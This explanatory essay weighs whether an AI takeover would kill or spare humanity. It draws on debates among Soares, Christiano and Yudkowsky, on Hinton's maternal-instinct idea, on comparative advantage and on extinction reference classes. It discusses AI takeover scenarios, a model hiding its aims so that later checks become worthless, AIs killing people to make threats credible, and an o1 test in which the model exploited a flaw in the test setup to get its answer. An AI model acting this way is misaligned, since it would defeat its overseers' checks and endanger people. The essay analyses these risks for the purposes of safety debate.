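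However, judging is not always easier. Few people could find a hidden error in a bridge's design before the bridge collapsed, although anyone could see the collapse. Mistakes could also accumulate. If each generation of AI had a 95% chance of passing on the intended aims, ten successive handovers would all succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Developers who caught and corrected failures would improve these odds, but a model that hid its aims could make later checks worthless.

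In *Niceness is unnatural*, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers the related hope that an AI trained among other agents and rewarded for treating them well might come to care about them. He and Yudkowsky are both pessimistic. Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depends on many accidents of our history, such as our need to trade favours and our habit of understanding others by imagining ourselves in their place.

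The AI researcher Paul Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from that list. If many different things can produce kindness, other minds will probably have some of them too. AI systems imitate people, who are often kind, and developers reward them for behaving well, whereas human kindness evolved without anyone aiming for it. Christiano accepts that one difference favours the pessimists. Evolution shaped humans before they were very clever, but developers keep training AI as it becomes more intelligent. If they trained it long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap, it would eventually stop being kind.

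Training can produce results that nobody wanted. After GPT-4o was trained to write insecure code, it produced text about enslaving humans. But developers noticed that result and could study it, whereas mammoths could not study the humans who hunted them. Developers' influence over AI is a reason to expect it to differ from a wild competitor. How much protection that influence provides depends on whether training instils the aims developers intend, and whether developers mean well towards the rest of humanity.

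### The price of sparing people

An AI that didn't acquire its makers' aims could still let people live if doing so took almost none of its resources. Soares argued against relying on this in *But why would the AI kill us?* An indifferent AI can take the energy in living things as well as the Sun's. If it enclosed the Sun to capture its light, the Earth would freeze. People might also build a second superintelligence, and killing them could be easier than guarding against a rival.

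In response, Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. If so, even a weak wish to keep people alive would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on helping animals and on treating fictional characters well. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

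Christiano and Soares then argued about whether human behavior suggests how AI would treat weaker creatures. Their exchange began in the comments on Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, and *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) reprints much of it. Christiano said that people kill cows when it helps them achieve something, but not for arbitrarily small gains. He thought humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to what weaker creatures want. Since humans are the only very intelligent minds we can examine, he saw no reason to be confident that AI would be a million times less kind.

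Soares doubted that people are kind in this sense. He said he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them become creatures that understood friendship. He argued that an AI could likewise "care" about people and turn them into something they would not recognise. Christiano replied that most people who tried to help a creature would stop if it hated the help. Soares partly conceded, and moved towards thinking that an AI with unintended goals might change people to suit itself instead of killing them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the debate took place, suggested that an AI might start with something like human kindness and, after long reflection, decide that kindness meant replacing existing people with better ones.

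The history of conservation gives both men some support. By common estimates, the world spends more than $100 billion a year on protecting nature, or roughly a thousandth of its income. Some of that money protects water supplies and tourism, but the rest still seems to exceed Christiano's figure of a millionth. But keeping cats off Stephens Island would have taken little effort, and nobody did it in time to save Lyall's wren. The lighthouse keepers may not have known what harm the cats would do, whereas a very capable AI could hardly be unaware of the harm it was doing, so ignorance is a less likely cause of human extinction than it was of the wren's. Protecting wild animals also often takes a noticeable share of what local people have, while an AI with a whole solar system could spare the Earth by giving up a much smaller share.

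Yudkowsky (2024) argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a superintelligence would not spare Earth's sunlight merely because it would be giving up so little. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then $170 billion, is about $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Yudkowsky concedes that Arnault could spend the money if he wanted to, and says that whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

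Christiano would agree that an AI that places no value on people's survival would not spare them, however few resources it would lose by doing so. An AI would spare people if it valued their survival more than what it could otherwise do with those resources. Because the Solar System is so large, they would be a tiny share of the AI's total, so even a slight concern for people could be enough. The disagreement is over how likely an AI is to have that concern, and whether it would have a stronger wish to use the Earth for something else.

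Yudkowsky also expects companies not to settle for an AI that seeks only a little sunlight, because a more ambitious one would earn more. He cites a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 in which the computer it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test equipment, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer. The test shows that o1 persisted at a task, but not that it would keep seeking resources without limit once the task was done.

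Even a mildly kind AI could kill many people before it had enough resources that sparing them would take only a small share. Christiano thinks the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover would be war between powerful AIs, since a side that expanded a few days faster might win. A weaker AI might also kill people to make its threats credible. An AI could do either without malice, and mild goodwill might not stop it.

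*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2025) estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average and would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. Together, these figures imply that takeovers short of extinction would kill about a third of people on average. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin considers such intermediate death tolls unlikely. He expects either relatively few deaths or complete extinction because people would fight back, though neither his forecast nor Greenblatt's is based on data.

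Humanity could survive without regaining control. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that AIs might keep humanity alive, much as people would hesitate to wipe out an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People would then live on whatever the AIs allowed them. This is very different from extinction, but it is the outcome Russell's gorilla problem describes.

### A mother and her baby

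Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that a baby and its mother were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. A baby cannot force its mother to do anything, but she finds its crying hard to bear and wants it to do well. Hinton proposed that developers try to give AI something like a maternal instinct, though he admitted that he did not know how.

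The example of a mother and her baby shows that a large difference in ability need not harm the weaker party. The baby is safe because its mother cares about it for its own sake and would not want to stop caring. But evolution gave mothers this instinct because babies carry their genes, and people have no such relation to AI. Animals do sometimes care for unrelated young. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has thrown the warbler's own eggs out of the nest, because it cannot tell that the chick is not its own. Relying on a similar deception is unlikely to work on an AI more intelligent than people.

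Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, disagreed at the same conference with Hinton's comparison of AI to a mother and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. A good mother constantly overrules her baby, and the baby eventually grows up, but humanity might never become independent of AI. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, preferred to build AI that can only pursue the objectives people give it, within fixed limits. His proposal would leave people with more control, but like Hinton's it requires engineers to give a machine the right aims. Yudkowsky complains that whenever he refutes the argument that AI would spare Earth some sunlight because it would lose so little, people switch to the hope that AI will "love us like parents". The two hopes are separate, but both depend on AI caring about people at least a little.

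### Trade without a living wage

Trade could protect people from an AI that did not care about them. According to the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that trade hot dogs and buns.

| Country | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
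|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at making both hot dogs and buns, but its advantage is larger in buns. In the six hours Freedonia takes to make 10 hot dogs, it could make 22.5 buns, while Sylvania gives up only 15 buns to make 10 hot dogs. So Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, Freedonia makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns, and Sylvania trades 15 hot dogs for 30 of Freedonia's buns. Each ends up with the 30 hot dogs and 30 buns it wanted, with less work than if it had made them all itself.

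The law of comparative advantage assumes that both countries will continue to exist. It shows that both sides can gain from trade, but not that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. Suppose a translator can do 20 pages a day, and an AI system does the same work for five cents a page. Customers will then pay the translator at most $1 a day. She may still be better off accepting that than earning nothing, but it won't cover her food and rent. Similarly, horses could still pull carts after tractors arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay.

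The price of AI work may not fall that far. If chips are scarce, a company that uses one for translation gives up what it could earn by using the chip for something else, so translating at five cents a page may not be worthwhile. People could also move to work that AI does poorly or that customers want a human to do, such as nursing. Both protections could weaken as companies build more chips and better robots.

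A stronger party may also want the land the weaker one lives on. Yudkowsky notes that Europeans did not always find it more profitable to trade with Native Americans than to take their land. Imagine ten people living on a field, whose work is worth a total of $10 a day, while solar panels there would earn $100. If the ten own the field and courts protect their title, they can rent it out and live much better than before. If they do not own it, or nobody enforces their rights, the solar company gains by removing them. Comparative advantage is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from their property right, which protects them only as long as somebody with enough power upholds it.

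Soares adds that trade would end once an AI could turn a person's body, or the resources that support it, into a better trading partner. That requires technology far beyond anything that exists, but the simpler problem of people being unable to afford to live could arise much earlier.

### Which past cases AI resembles

Extinction rates in the groups counted earlier ranged from almost zero to 100%, so the choice of which group to compare AI with matters more than any single rate. A fair choice has to start from the features of AI.

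| Possible reference class | Main resemblance to people facing AI | Main difference | Usual outcome for the weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All species that people have assessed | One side much more capable | Many had little contact with people | Survival |
| The largest land mammals | They bred slowly and had few places to escape | They could not foresee or negotiate | Extinction |
| Other human species | They made tools and learned from one another | Capability gap uncertain | Extinction, with some absorption |
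| Peoples under colonial conquest | Both sides could plan, bargain and form alliances | Both sides were human, and disease killed many | Loss of land and self-government, many deaths, usually survival |
| Horses after tractors | A machine took over their work | Their owners controlled their breeding | Steep decline, then survival |
| Earlier dangerous technologies | People made them and could regulate them | They had no aims of their own | Accidents and deaths, but no extinction |

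None of these classes combines the features that matter most. People make AI, supply it and can see it coming, which no animal did with humans. But if AI overtook them, it would be the first technology able to work against its makers' plans. Colonial conquest is closer to the AI case than any animal extinction in one respect, because the weaker side understood much of what was happening and resisted. It also shows that the stronger side doesn't have to be united. As a commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* observes, colonial powers fought one another constantly while they took over other people's countries.

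Population theory suggests judging how well the record applies to AI by niche overlap, the extent to which two species need the same resources. People need food, fresh water and breathable air, whereas AI needs electricity, metals and cooling. The overlap is small today, apart from land and power, so coexistence should be easier than between two grazing animals. The overlap could increase if AI expanded enough to need most of the land or to heat the planet with its waste heat. The record of species is therefore more relevant to a future in which AI has outgrown human control of its supplies than to the present.

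### From an analogy to a probability

About 0.5% of the species that the Red List has assessed have died out since 1500, while 81% of the largest plant-eating land mammals died out over a much longer period. Suppose two people estimate the risk of extinction from these two classes alone. The one who thinks AI is equally likely to resemble either class gets 41%, and the one who gives the large mammals a weight of one in ten gets 9%. They agree on the facts about the animals, so their estimates differ only because they judge AI differently.

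Even if past extinctions were a perfect reference class for AI, they would help estimate only part of the risk. For extinction to happen by this route, the first three of Ngo's four claims, about the AIs that people will build and the goals those AIs will have, would first have to come true. If someone gave those three claims together a 20% chance, and extinction a 40% chance if they all came true, the risk by this route would be 8%. The history of species can inform the 40% estimate, but it provides almost no evidence about the 20%.

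Experts' estimates do not settle the matter. *The Problem* quotes Hinton as calling a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years a reasonable number, and as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%. The two figures may refer to different periods or outcomes, but both are judgments, since there are no past cases from which to count a rate.

An analogy can still justify raising a probability that someone set too low for a bad reason. Someone who puts the risk near zero because machines feel no hatred should raise it after learning about the Rocky Mountain locust, since that reason no longer holds. How far to raise it depends on measurements of AI itself, such as how often training produces aims developers did not want and how long data centres could run without human repairs.
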